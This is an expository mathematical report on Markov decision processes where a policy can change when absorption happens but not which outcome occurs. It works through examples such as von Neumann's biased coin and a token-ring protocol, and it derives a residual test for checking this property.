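# Delay-only control in Markov decision processes: when a policy can change the time of the end but not the probabilities of how it ends

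## Absorbing Markov chains and decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with random outcomes. At each step, the process is in some state, and a decision-maker picks one of the actions available in that state. The process then moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Operations research and reinforcement learning both use this model.

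Many such processes can end in more than one way. A gambler goes broke or reaches a target, and a patient recovers or dies. A decision-maker may influence which ending occurs, how long it takes to occur, or both. In some models, the choice of actions changes the waiting time but not the probability of any ending. "Delay-only control" is a descriptive name for this situation, which has no settled name in the literature. Most of the mathematics for studying it is old and starts with absorbing Markov chains.

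### States, actions and policies

A finite MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each state, and the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use nearly the same set-up in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, but add a cost to each step. Costs are not needed yet because they affect which policy is best, but not what a policy can change.

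A state $s$ is absorbing if $P(s|s,a)=1$ for every action $a$, so that the process never leaves it. Let $X_n$ be the state after $n$ steps. The absorption time $T$ is the first $n$ at which $X_n$ is absorbing, and the outcome $J$ is the absorbing state reached at that time. If the process never reaches an absorbing state, $T$ is infinite and there is no $J$. All other states are called transient, which is a little misleading in a decision process because a policy may be able to keep the process in them forever.

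A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Piunovskiy and Zhang, in *On the continuity of the projection mapping from strategic measures*, call policies "strategies" and sort them by how much information they use. The most general kind can use the whole history of states and actions. A Markov policy uses only the present state and the number of steps so far, and a stationary policy uses only the present state. A deterministic stationary policy assigns one fixed action to each state.

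### Fixing a policy leaves a Markov chain

Suppose the decision-maker commits to a stationary policy $\pi$, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$. Nothing remains to be decided, and the process moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$P_\pi(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a).$$

This is an ordinary Markov chain: the next state depends on the present one and on nothing else. (A history-dependent policy does not in general give a chain on the same states, because the next move can also depend on the past.) Listing the transient states first and the absorbing states last puts the table of transition probabilities into the block form that textbooks call canonical:

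$$P_\pi=\begin{pmatrix} Q & R\\ 0 & I\end{pmatrix}.$$

The block $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving from one transient state to another, and $R$ holds the probabilities of moving from a transient state to an absorbing one. The bottom row shows only that the chain never leaves an absorbing state.

Three quantities follow from $Q$ and $R$, and LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* has proofs of all three. Start with visits. The probability of being in transient state $v$ after $n$ steps, having started in $u$, is the $(u,v)$ entry of $Q^n$. Each visit counts as one, so the expected number of visits to $v$ is the sum of those entries over all $n$, and the full table of expected visits is

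$$N=I+Q+Q^2+\cdots=(I-Q)^{-1}.$$

The last step is the matrix version of summing a geometric series. Multiplying out gives $(I-Q)(I+Q+\cdots+Q^n)=I-Q^{n+1}$, and if $Q^{n+1}$ tends to zero as $n$ grows, the right-hand side tends to $I$. The sum starts with $I$ because the starting position counts as a visit.

The process spends each step before absorption in exactly one transient state, so the expected number of steps from $u$ to absorption is the sum of the expected visits in row $u$ of $N$. The vector of mean absorption times is therefore $t=N\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Adding up visits also works for policies that use the history, where no matrix $Q$ is available. Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *Further remarks on absorbing Markov decision processes*, count expected visits to state-action pairs and note that the total equals the expected hitting time.

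To end in outcome $j$, the process must jump into $j$ from some transient state $v$. Starting from $u$, it makes an average of $N_{uv}$ visits to $v$, and each visit has probability $R_{vj}$ of producing the jump. Summing $N_{uv}R_{vj}$ over $v$ gives the expected number of jumps into $j$. The jump can happen at most once, so this expected number equals the probability that it happens, and the matrix of absorption probabilities is $B=NR$. We also write $h_j(s)$ for the entry of $B$ for start $s$ and outcome $j$.

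In an example from LibreTexts, a man starts at corner 1, 2 or 3 of a street and walks one block left or right with equal probability until he reaches his home at corner 0 or a bar at corner 4. The row of $N$ for corner 2 is $(1, 2, 1)$, so from there he visits corner 1 once on average, corner 2 twice (counting the start) and corner 3 once. These sum to a mean walking time of 4 steps. He can go home only from corner 1, where he does so half the time, so he ends up at home with probability $1\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. If he starts at corner 1, the mean time is 3 steps and the probability of ending up at home is $\tfrac34$.

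### When the inverse exists

All of this requires $I-Q$ to be invertible, and for that the policy must be proper, meaning that under it the process reaches an absorbing state with probability 1 from every starting state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis trace the notion to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the minimum expected time.

In a finite model, a stationary policy is proper if and only if every state has a path of positive-probability transitions to the destination under that policy, according to lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal. Like Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, the notes assume a single destination. When there are several outcomes, merging all the absorbing states into one preserves $T$ but discards $J$. The theory of minimising the cost of reaching one destination is therefore very useful for analysing $T$ but gives no direct information about $J$.

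In a finite chain, absorption is certain if every transient state has a path to an absorbing state. Let $m$ be a number of steps within which absorption is possible from every transient state, and let $p<1$ be the largest probability, over transient starting states, of not being absorbed within $m$ steps. The probability of not being absorbed within $km$ steps is then at most $p^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows, so $Q^n\to 0$. If $x=Qx$ for some vector $x$, then $x=Q^nx$ for every $n$, so $x=0$. Hence $I-Q$ is invertible. The same bound shows that the mean of $T$ is at most $m/(1-p)$.

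Conversely, suppose the policy is improper, and let $x(s)$ be the probability of never being absorbed from $s$. Looking one step ahead gives $x=Qx$. Since the policy is improper, $x$ is not zero, so $I-Q$ has no inverse.

In a model with finitely many states, a proper stationary policy always has a finite mean absorption time. This can fail when there are infinitely many states. Piunovskiy and Zhang describe a model with states $1,2,3,\dots$ in which state $x$ moves to the absorbing state with probability $1/2^x$ and otherwise stays put. The mean time from $x$ is $2^x$, which is finite for every $x$. But if the starting state is random, with probability $\tfrac25(\tfrac35)^{x-1}$ of being $x$, the overall mean is infinite, even though absorption is certain.

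Piunovskiy and Zhang use "absorbing MDP" only for a model in which every policy has a finite expected time to reach one particular absorbing state. A model with two possible outcomes does not meet this definition if one of them is the target state, because a process that ends in the other never reaches it. In this report, $T$ is instead the time to reach any absorbing state.

### Two speeds

The smallest example of the whole subject has one transient state $s$, two outcomes $A$ and $B$, and two actions. "Fast" goes to $A$ or $B$ with probability 0.5 each. "Slow" stays in $s$ with probability 0.9 and goes to $A$ or $B$ with probability 0.05 each. With a single transient state, $Q$ and $N$ are plain numbers and $N=1/(1-Q)$. (In the table, the column headed $NR$ holds the matrix of absorption probabilities, to avoid a clash with the outcome $B$.)

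| Policy in $s$ | $Q$ | $R$ (to $A$, to $B$) | $N$ | $NR$ (end in $A$, in $B$) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Always slow | 0.9 | 0.05, 0.05 | 10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 10 |
| A fresh coin flip each step | 0.45 | 0.275, 0.275 | 1.82 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.82 |

All three rows have the same outcome probabilities but different mean times. The distributions of ending times also differ in more than their means. Under "always fast" the process ends after exactly one step, while under "always slow" it has probability $0.9^{20}$, about 12%, of still running after twenty steps.

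The coin-flip row shows 1.82 steps, well below the midpoint between 1 and 10, because a decision-maker who flips again at every step will soon choose "fast". Flipping once and keeping the result gives the midpoint, 5.5 steps, but that policy has to remember the first flip and so is not stationary.

The actions' immediate effects are a poor guide to their effects on the final outcome. "Fast" is ten times as likely as "slow" to lead to $A$ on the next step, but it makes $A$ no more likely in the end. A small change in the immediate probabilities can also have a much larger effect on the outcome. If "slow" instead goes to $A$ with probability 0.06 and to $B$ with probability 0.04, still staying with probability 0.9, the shift is only one percentage point per step. But the process visits $s$ ten times on average, so $A$ now has probability 0.6, and the decision-maker can influence the outcome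 by choosing between the actions.

In the example, as the probability of staying, $Q$, rises from 0.9 towards 1 with the two exits kept equally likely, the mean time $1/(1-Q)$ grows without limit, while $A$ and $B$ keep probability 0.5 each. At $Q = 1$ the inverse does not exist, and the chain never reaches $A$ or $B$.

### Harmonic functions and martingales

The equality in the table came from dividing one number by another. A more useful way to see it does not require computing $N$.

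A function $f$ of the state is harmonic for a chain if its value at each transient state equals its expected value one step later:

$$f(s)=\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s,s')\,f(s').$$

Absorption probabilities are harmonic because the chance of ending in $A$ from any state is the average of the chances from the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities. In the two-speed example, $h_A$ is 1 at $A$, 0 at $B$ and 0.5 at $s$. The expected next value from $s$ is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5$ under "fast" and $0.9\times0.5+0.05\times1+0.05\times0=0.5$ under "slow", so $h_A$ is harmonic for both chains.

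Doyle and Snell (2000), in *Random walks and electric networks*, show that in an absorbing chain the values of a harmonic function at the absorbing states determine its values everywhere else. To prove that a guessed function gives the probability of ending in $A$, it is therefore enough to check that it is harmonic, equals 1 at $A$ and equals 0 at every other absorbing state.

Mean absorption time obeys a similar equation with an extra 1 for the step just taken, $t(s)=1+\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s,s')\,t(s')$, where $t$ is zero at the absorbing states. For "slow" this becomes $10=1+0.9\times10$, and for "fast" it becomes $1=1+0$. No single function $t$ satisfies both equations, so the example's two actions differ in mean absorption time even though they give the same outcome probabilities.

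A martingale is the same idea followed along a run of the process. Doyle and Snell explain it as a player's fortune in a fair game, where the expected fortune after the next play equals the present one. If $M_n$ is the fortune after $n$ plays, then

$$E[M_{n+1}\mid \text{the history up to step } n]=M_n.$$

In the two-speed example, the fortune $M_n=h_A(X_n)$ stays at 0.5 while the process is in $s$, then jumps to 1 if the outcome is $A$ or to 0 if it is $B$. The expected final fortune is therefore the probability of $A$, and it equals 0.5 if the game is fair right up to the end. The argument also holds when the decision-maker changes speed, so any pattern that is sure to end, such as five slow steps followed by a fast one, gives $A$ probability 0.5.

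The "if" in that argument is necessary because a fair game can stop being fair when the player chooses when to leave. In Doyle and Snell's example, a gambler matches pennies, may go into debt without limit, and quits once he is one penny ahead. He will eventually get ahead, so he is certain to profit from a fair game. Their version of the stopping theorem rules this out by assuming that the world contains a finite amount of money. Here, the function $h_A$ rules it out because its values stay between 0 and 1. The game must also end. An action that stayed in $s$ with certainty would be fair, but a player who used it forever would hold a fortune of 0.5 and never reach an outcome.

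A reader can check a model with one transient state and two actions by hand. A model with twenty transient states and three actions in each has $3^{20}$ deterministic stationary policies, about 3.5 billion, each with its own $Q$ and $R$, plus the policies that randomise or use the history. How can one tell, in a model this large, that the choices affect only the time of absorption?

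## Stating what must stay fixed and what may vary

Before checking a model, one needs an exact statement of what to check. Let $S_0$ be a set of start states and $\Pi$ a class of policies. Delay-only control over $\Pi$ from $S_0$ consists of two conditions. The outcome condition is that, for every start state $s$ in $S_0$, every pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in $\Pi$, and every outcome $j$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_s^{\pi}(J=j)=\Pr\nolimits_s^{\pi'}(J=j).$$

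The timing condition is that, for some start state in $S_0$, some pair of policies in $\Pi$ and some number of steps $n$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_s^{\pi}(T\le n)\neq\Pr\nolimits_s^{\pi'}(T\le n).$$

From each start state, all the policies share one distribution of the outcome $J$, and from at least one start state, two of them differ in the distribution of the ending time $T$. One pair of policies with different distributions of $T$ from the same start state proves the timing condition, but the outcome condition must be shown for all policies and start states. The conditions treat $J$ and $T$ separately, so one outcome may still be more common among the runs that end early.

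Model checking, the automatic verification of a formal model against a stated property, has a concept close to the outcome condition. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability of reaching a set of states "approximately scheduler-independent" if any two policies (schedulers) give probabilities within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ and requiring this for every outcome gives the outcome condition. The formula needs two policies, because with only one it would compare a probability with itself and always hold. HyperProb, an older tool used for comparison in the paper, allows only one policy per formula and so does not directly support the property. Scheduler independence has no timing condition, so a process in which no action makes any difference also satisfies it.

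### One start state or all

Both conditions can hold from one start state and fail from another. In an example from Gerlach and colleagues, a robot crosses a square grid by a fixed route, right along the bottom edge and then up to a target in the top right corner. The policy chooses the moves of a janitor, who can block the robot by standing in the next cell on its route. If the janitor starts in the top right corner, the robot's probability of arriving is the same under every policy, to within 0.00001. If the janitor starts one cell away, he can always stop the robot. The results were the same on grids with sides of 10, 100 and 200 cells.

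For outcomes, a claim about all start states is therefore stronger than a claim about one. For timing, it is enough that $T$ differs between policies from at least one start state. It can't differ from every start state, because a process that starts in an absorbing state has $T=0$ under any policy.

Averaging over a random start can hide a policy's control over the outcome. Suppose the process starts in $u$ or $v$ with equal probability and ends after one step. Action $x$ leads to outcome $A$ with probability 0.6 from $u$ and 0.4 from $v$, and action $y$ reverses these probabilities. A decision-maker who must commit to one action before seeing the start gets $A$ with probability 0.5, whichever action they choose. One who sees the start first can get $A$ with probability 0.6 by using $x$ in $u$ and $y$ in $v$.

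### What counts as an outcome

If every policy is certain to reach the same absorbing state, $J$ is constant and the outcome condition holds automatically, so any control of timing is delay-only control. For example, a driver who has one destination and is sure to get there can choose a slow or a fast road but cannot change where the journey ends. The shortest path problems of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis are of this kind when every policy is proper. So are absorbing MDPs in the strict sense used by Zhang and Zheng and by Piunovskiy and Zhang, which allows only one ending.

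This verdict tells us very little about the process, because it holds simply because there is only one possible ending. Changing all the other transition probabilities would not affect the verdict on outcomes as long as the same ending remained certain. In the two-speed example, by contrast, a small change to the exits of "slow" was enough to create outcome control.

An analyst can also produce a single outcome by merging several under one label. Merging adds their probabilities, so it can hide outcome control but cannot create it. Splitting a label can reveal hidden control.

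*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) uses a protocol by Israeli and Jalfon as an example, and it shows how much the labels matter. Several computer processes are arranged in a ring, and some of them hold tokens. At each step a scheduler picks one process with a token, which passes it to its left or right neighbour with equal probability. Tokens that meet merge into one. Under every schedule, the ring is certain to reach a state with a single token. If one process is broken and never passes its token on, the ring is still certain to reach such a state, but the last token always ends up at the broken process, so the label "one token left" cannot distinguish the working ring from the broken one.

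Suppose a working ring of four processes starts with a token at every process and stops as soon as one token is left. The scheduler has no control over the outcome if the only outcome is "one token left", but it has complete control if the outcome is which process holds the last token. It can leave the last token with process 1, for example, by never picking process 1, because the other tokens then keep moving until they merge into that one.

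The same ring shows why it matters whether "timing" means the mean time or the whole distribution. The first step always leaves three tokens side by side. Whatever the scheduler picks, the expected number of further steps is 5 from there, 4 from two tokens on opposite sides of the ring, and 3 from two adjacent tokens. From three tokens, for instance, picking the middle one always leaves two on opposite sides, and $5=1+4$. Picking an end one leaves two adjacent tokens half the time and three tokens otherwise, and $5=1+\tfrac12\times3+\tfrac12\times5$. The mean total is therefore 6 steps under every schedule. But a scheduler that picks an end token has probability $\tfrac14$ of finishing by step 3, while one that picks the middle token cannot finish by then. If the outcome is "one token left", the scheduler has delay-only control when timing means the distribution of $T$, but no control when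 timing means the average of $T$.

The definition above in effect counts "never" as an outcome, since policies that agree on the probability of every ending must also agree on the probability of no ending. If the two-speed example also had an action "wait" that never leaves $s$, it would therefore fail the outcome condition, because waiting forever gives $A$ probability 0. Restricting $\Pi$ to policies that are sure to end restores the condition. In their calculations, Gerlach and colleagues represent the option of staying forever by adding an absorbing state.

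### Which policies

Adding policies to $\Pi$ can break the outcome condition but cannot restore it. It can also create timing control but cannot remove it. A claim of delay-only control is therefore incomplete without its policy class. Zhang and Zheng include the class in the name of a related property. They call a model "$\Lambda$-uniformly absorbing" if the expected time spent after step $n$ shrinks to zero at a common rate for all policies in the set $\Lambda$.

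Allowing policies to use memory or randomisation does not change whether the outcome condition holds from a given start state, provided that the class contains all deterministic stationary policies. Gerlach and colleagues prove that if any two policies differ in their probability of reaching a set of states, then so do some two deterministic stationary policies. Other restrictions can change whether the condition holds, such as limits on what the decision-maker sees before choosing or a requirement that choices made in different states agree.

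Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues (2024), in *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism*, give an example of how the possible outcome probabilities depend on what the decision-maker sees. An adversary guesses the result of a fair coin flip, and the outcome is whether the guess matches the flip. If he guesses before the flip, the probability of a match is exactly $\tfrac12$ however he guesses. If he sees the flip first, he can make that probability anything from 0 to 1.

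### Von Neumann's coin

John von Neumann described in 1951 a way to get a fair result from a biased coin. Flip it twice, keep the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. Let $p$ be the probability of 0 on each flip. The sequences 01 and 10 both have probability $p(1-p)$, so the procedure is equally likely to return 0 or 1, whatever $p$ is. Each round of two flips ends the procedure with probability $2p(1-p)$. The mean number of rounds is the reciprocal of that, and the mean number of flips is twice as large:

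$$E[T]=\frac{2}{2p(1-p)}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

The expected number of flips is 4 at $p=0.5$ and about 11.1 at $p=0.9$. If a policy consists of choosing one $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 and keeping it, the coin is an example of delay-only control.

Choosing a new bias for each round does not change this. If a whole round counts as one step, then at $p=0.9$ the step ends in 01 or 10 with probability 0.09 each and repeats with probability 0.82, which is the two-speed example with different numbers. Zilberstein and colleagues prove the result for a program in which an adversary sets the bias before each round, choosing from a finite list of values between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Each round ends the procedure with probability at least $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so it ends with probability 1, and the result is exactly fair. *Probabilistic Concurrent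 Reasoning in Outcome Logic* (2024) extends the proof to a bias that a concurrent program can change every round. It also notes that the procedure may never end if the bias can be 0 or 1.

In both proofs the two flips within a round have the same bias. Suppose instead that 0 has probability $q$ on the first flip and $r$ on the second. Then 01 has probability $q(1-r)$ and 10 has probability $(1-q)r$, and the difference between them is $q-r$. If the bias may be anything from 0.59 to 0.61 on each flip, the policy that most favours 01 takes $q=0.61$ and $r=0.59$. The two probabilities are then 0.2501 and 0.2301, and the probability that the procedure ends with 01 is

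$$\frac{0.2501}{0.2501+0.2301}\approx0.521.$$

Swapping the two biases gives 0.479. Letting the second bias depend on the first result does not widen this range, because a low $r$ makes 01 more likely after a 0 and 10 less likely after a 1.

| Choice of bias within [0.59, 0.61] | Probability of ending with 01 | Mean number of flips |
|---|---|---|
| One bias for the whole run | 0.5 | 4.13 to 4.20 |
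| A new bias for each round | 0.5 | 4.13 to 4.20 |
| A new bias for each flip | 0.479 to 0.521 | 4.07 to 4.27 |

The two policies at the ends of the 0.479 to 0.521 range both have a 0.4802 chance of ending in each round, so $T$ has the same distribution under both. If $\Pi$ contained only those two, it would give outcome control without timing control, the reverse of delay-only control.

Gerlach and colleagues checked this case by computer, allowing a new bias for each flip. They found that the probabilities of 01 and 10 are not always equal but always agree to within 0.05, consistent with the largest gap calculated above, about 0.042. Their later paper reports the check with a tolerance of 0.1, which is also consistent. Their formula compares two outcomes under one policy, while the outcome condition compares one outcome under two policies. For this coin, the largest gap is the same in both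 comparisons because swapping the biases swaps the outcomes. But a process that ended 70/30 under every policy would satisfy the outcome condition and fail their test.

The policy with 0.61 on the first flip and 0.59 on the second is deterministic and stationary, since the state records whether a flip is the first or the second of its round. An interval Markov chain, a common way to describe uncertain probabilities, gives only a range for each transition probability. As Gerlach and colleagues explain, a "static" reading fixes the probabilities in each state permanently, while a "dynamic" reading lets them change at every visit. Neither reading makes the coin fair, because the two flips of a round happen in different states and even the static reading allows them different biases. Fairness needs an extra constraint that links those states.

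Longer rounds make the procedure more sensitive to a varying bias. Suppose each round has $2N$ flips and the procedure keeps the first result if the round contains as many 0s as 1s. With one fixed bias this is still fair, because all sequences with the same number of 0s are equally likely whatever $p$ is, a fact that a sample proof in *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses to extend von Neumann's method. With a bias anywhere in [0.59, 0.61] on each flip, Gerlach and colleagues found that equality within 0.1 holds for two flips and fails for twenty. (One sentence of their paper has twenty flips passing, but their table of results has a failure. The table is right. A policy can use 0.61 on the first flip, then 0.59 after an initial 0 or 0.61 after an initial 1, and adjust only the last flip to favour balance in the first case and prevent it in the second.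 That already gives a gap of about 0.116.)

### What a claim must specify

A claim of delay-only control is complete only if it gives the following:

- The start state or states. If the start is random, the claim should say whether the outcome probabilities agree from each start or only on average.
- The class of policies, including what the decision-maker sees before each choice and any rule that ties choices in different states together.
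- The outcomes, and which absorbing states share a label. If only one outcome is possible, the claim should say so.
- The treatment of runs that never end: whether "never" is an outcome, or whether the class excludes policies that allow it.
- The measure of time. This means the unit (flips or rounds, for the coin) and whether the comparison uses the mean or the whole distribution.
- Whether the outcome probabilities agree exactly or within a tolerance, and how large the tolerance is.

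For the coin, a complete claim would be: "Starting before the first flip, under any policy that sets one bias between 0.59 and 0.61 for each round, the procedure is certain to end and returns 0 or 1 with probability exactly 0.5 each. The distribution of the number of flips depends on the policy."

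## Checking that no policy changes the outcome probabilities

An analyst can check the outcome condition using a single policy, even though the condition compares every pair of policies. The analyst picks any stationary policy that is sure to end, computes the probability of each outcome from each state, and then checks whether taking a different action once would change those probabilities. If no action in any state would change them, every policy that is sure to end gives the same outcome probabilities.

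### The residual test

Suppose first that the model is finite and every policy is proper, so the process is certain to end whatever the decision-maker does. Choose one stationary policy $\pi$ as a reference, and let $h_j(s)$ be the probability of ending in outcome $j$ from state $s$ under $\pi$. The residual of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\delta_j(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,h_j(s')-h_j(s).$$

The quantity $\delta_j(s,a)$ is the change in the probability of $j$ when a decision-maker in $s$ takes $a$ once and then follows $\pi$. All policies, including randomised and history-dependent ones, give the same outcome probabilities from every state if and only if $\delta_j(s,a)=0$ for every transient state $s$, available action $a$ and outcome $j$.

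The example model has three transient states, $u$, $v$ and $w$, with two actions in each, and two outcomes, $A$ and $B$. The reference policy takes action 1 everywhere. From $v$, the process ends in $A$ with probability 0.75. From $u$ the probability is $0.4\times0.75+0.2=0.5$, and from $w$ it is also 0.5, because action 1 leads from $w$ to $u$.

| State | $h_A$ | Action | Next state | Expected $h_A$ after the action | Residual for $A$ |
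|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.5 | 1 | $v$ 0.4, $A$ 0.2, $B$ 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $u$ | 0.5 | 2 | $v$ 2/3, $B$ 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $v$ | 0.75 | 1 | $A$ 0.75, $B$ 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| $v$ | 0.75 | 2 | $u$ 0.5, $A$ 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| $w$ | 0.5 | 1 | $u$ 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $w$ | 0.5 | 2 | $v$ 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In $u$, only action 1 can lead straight to $A$, which it does with probability 0.2. Both actions still have a residual of zero, because action 2 is more likely to lead to $v$, from which there is a good chance of reaching $A$. Only action 2 in $w$ has a nonzero residual. The model fails the test because a decision-maker who starts in $w$ can choose between a 0.5 and a 0.75 probability of reaching $A$.

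### Proof

Start with the case where every residual is zero. Let the decision-maker use any policy at all, and follow the value $h_j(X_n)$ along the run. Suppose the process is in transient state $x$ after $n$ steps and the policy, given the history so far, takes action $a$ with probability $\alpha(a)$. The expected next value is

$$\sum_a\alpha(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'|x,a)\,h_j(s')=\sum_a\alpha(a)\,h_j(x)=h_j(x).$$

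The weights $\alpha(a)$ may depend on the past in any way, but they multiply equal numbers and sum to 1, so they drop out. Once the process has ended, the value no longer changes. Hence $h_j(X_n)$ is a martingale under every policy, and its expectation after $n$ steps is still $h_j(s)$, where $s$ is the start. Splitting that expectation according to whether the process has ended gives

$$h_j(s)=\Pr(J=j,\ T\le n)+E\big[h_j(X_n)\,\mathbf 1_{\{T>n\}}\big],$$

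where $\mathbf 1_{\{T>n\}}$ is 1 if the process is still running after $n$ steps and 0 otherwise. Since $h_j$ lies between 0 and 1, the last term lies between 0 and $\Pr(T>n)$. The process is certain to end, so this term tends to zero as $n$ grows, and $\Pr(J=j)=h_j(s)$ for the arbitrary policy as well as for $\pi$.

Conversely, suppose that some residual $\delta_j(s,a)$ is not zero. Starting in $s$, a decision-maker who follows $\pi$ throughout ends in $j$ with probability $h_j(s)$, while one who takes $a$ first and then follows $\pi$ ends in $j$ with probability $h_j(s)+\delta_j(s,a)$. These probabilities differ, so the outcome condition fails.

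The second policy is not stationary, because its action in $s$ depends on whether the first step is over. But a stationary policy that takes $a$ on every visit to $s$ moves the probability of $j$ in the same direction and at least as far, because it starts in $s$ and adds the same residual on each visit. In the two-speed example with the 60/40 version of "slow", one slow step followed by a fast one raises the probability of $A$ from 0.5 to 0.51, and always going slowly raises it to 0.6.

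### One start state

A claim about a single start state $s_0$ requires checking only the states that the process can reach from $s_0$. If all residuals at those states are zero, the martingale argument works unchanged, because the process never visits any other state.

Conversely, suppose that $\delta_j(s,a)$ is nonzero at a state $s$ that the process can reach. Take a shortest sequence of states and actions leading from $s_0$ to $s$, and let $q>0$ be the probability that the process follows it when the decision-maker takes those actions. Consider two policies that both take the actions in the sequence and switch to $\pi$ as soon as the process departs from it. If the process reaches $s$ along this sequence, the first policy follows $\pi$ from there, while the second takes $a$ once and then follows $\pi$. Their probabilities of ending in $j$ differ by $q\,\delta_j(s,a)$, which is not zero.

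The check must cover every state that any sequence of actions can reach, including actions that the reference policy $\pi$ never takes. An action with zero residual may lead to a state that $\pi$ never visits, and a nonzero residual there still fails the check.

In the table's model, a process that starts in $u$ or $v$ never visits $w$, so the outcome condition holds from those two states. The timing condition also holds, because the mean absorption time from $u$ is 1.4 steps if the decision-maker always takes action 1 and 2.5 steps if they always take action 2. The decision-maker therefore has delay-only control from $u$ and outcome control from $w$.

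### The procedure and its cost

1. Check that every policy is certain to end.
2. List the states that the process can reach from the chosen start states, using any actions.
3. Choose a stationary reference policy and solve $(I-Q)h_j=R_j$, where $R_j$ is the column of $R$ for outcome $j$. Do this for every outcome except one.
4. Compute the residual of every action in every listed state for those outcomes. The outcome condition holds if they are all zero.

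The first step does not require a search over policies. *On reachability of Markov decision processes* (Li, Guo and Guo, 2023) studies how a controller can best avoid a set of failure states, and part of its algorithm can be used here by treating the absorbing states as the failure states. This part starts with the set of absorbing states, adds every state in which every action has a positive probability of moving into the set, and repeats until no more states can be added.

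If the set ends up containing every state, every policy is proper. In any transient state, every action has a positive probability of moving the process to a state that joined the set earlier. With $n$ transient states and a smallest positive transition probability $p$, the process therefore has probability at least $p^n$ of ending within $n$ steps. As with a single chain, this makes the process certain to end, even under policies that use the history. If some states never join the set, each of them has an action that is certain to keep the process among them. Under a policy that uses those actions, a process that starts in one of these states never ends.

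Step 3 can skip one outcome because the probabilities $h_j(s)$ sum to 1 over $j$ in every state. An action's residuals therefore sum to zero over the outcomes, so if all but one are zero, the last is too. This means that two outcomes require solving only one linear system. If there are more outcomes, the systems all have the same matrix $I-Q$, so a solver needs to factorise it only once, which takes about $\tfrac23n^3$ arithmetic operations by ordinary Gaussian elimination.

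For the model with twenty transient states, three actions in each and two outcomes, the check requires solving twenty equations in twenty unknowns and then computing sixty sums. If the reference policy is deterministic, twenty of these sums are unnecessary, because the actions it chooses have zero residuals by construction. Checking each policy separately would require solving about 3.5 billion linear systems.

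The proof works for any proper stationary reference policy $\pi$, but one that ends quickly is the best choice numerically. The largest row sum of $(I-Q)^{-1}$ is the longest mean absorption time under $\pi$, and rounding errors can grow roughly in proportion to it.

Rounding matters because the test checks whether a number is exactly zero. Giro (2012), in *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking*, notes that if all the transition probabilities are fractions of whole numbers, the outcome probabilities are too, and can be computed exactly. Exact arithmetic is slow, so Giro uses an ordinary model checker to find a candidate for the best policy, then confirms or improves it with exact arithmetic. In his experiments this was much faster than solving the whole problem exactly from a default starting point. He also found a model for which no stopping threshold expressible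 in standard 64-bit arithmetic led to the best policy. The residual test doesn't involve finding a best policy, so its exact version requires only solving one linear system in fractions and computing the sums. Without exact arithmetic, a residual of $10^{-15}$ may be a rounding error or a real effect, and how much a real one matters depends on how often the process can visit the state where it occurs.

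### Comparison with minimum and maximum probabilities

Model checkers usually handle such questions by computing the lowest and highest probability of reaching a given state over all policies. The outcome condition holds from a start state exactly when these two probabilities are equal for every outcome. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2022) recall in *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* that polynomial-time algorithms can find both probabilities, along with deterministic stationary policies that attain them. Gerlach and colleagues also reduce their comparisons of probabilities to minimising and maximising expected rewards, where a run earns a reward of 1 for reaching the target.

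The link between the two methods is visible in linear programming, which minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. When every policy is proper, the maximum probabilities of ending in $j$ are the smallest numbers $x(s)$ that satisfy

$$x(s)\ \ge\ \sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,x(s')$$

for every transient state and action, with $x=1$ at $j$ and $x=0$ at the other absorbing states. The minimum probabilities are the largest numbers that satisfy the reversed inequalities. Giro writes each inequality as an equation with an extra "slack" variable for the difference between the two sides, which must not be negative.

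When $x$ is set to the reference policy's probabilities $h_j$, the slack for action $a$ in state $s$ is $-\delta_j(s,a)$ in the maximisation problem and $+\delta_j(s,a)$ in the minimisation problem. The reference policy therefore maximises the probability of $j$ from every state if no residual is positive, and minimises it if no residual is negative. If all the residuals are zero, it does both, so the minimum and maximum are equal. In the table's model, the residuals for $A$ are zero or positive, so always taking action 1 minimises the probability of $A$ from every state but does not maximise it.

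The residual test takes less computation because it evaluates one policy without improving it, but it is less informative when the condition fails. The minimum and maximum give the full range of probabilities, here 0.5 to 0.75 from $w$, which an analyst can compare with a tolerance. It makes sense to run the residual test first and compute the minimum and maximum only if some residual is not zero.

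The outcome condition is easy to check partly because it concerns all policies, so it fails as soon as one action in one reachable state has a nonzero residual. By contrast, Gerlach and colleagues show that several questions about whether some deterministic stationary policy makes certain probabilities exactly equal are strongly NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for them exists unless P equals NP. Answering such a question may require searching through combinations of choices.

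### Conserving actions

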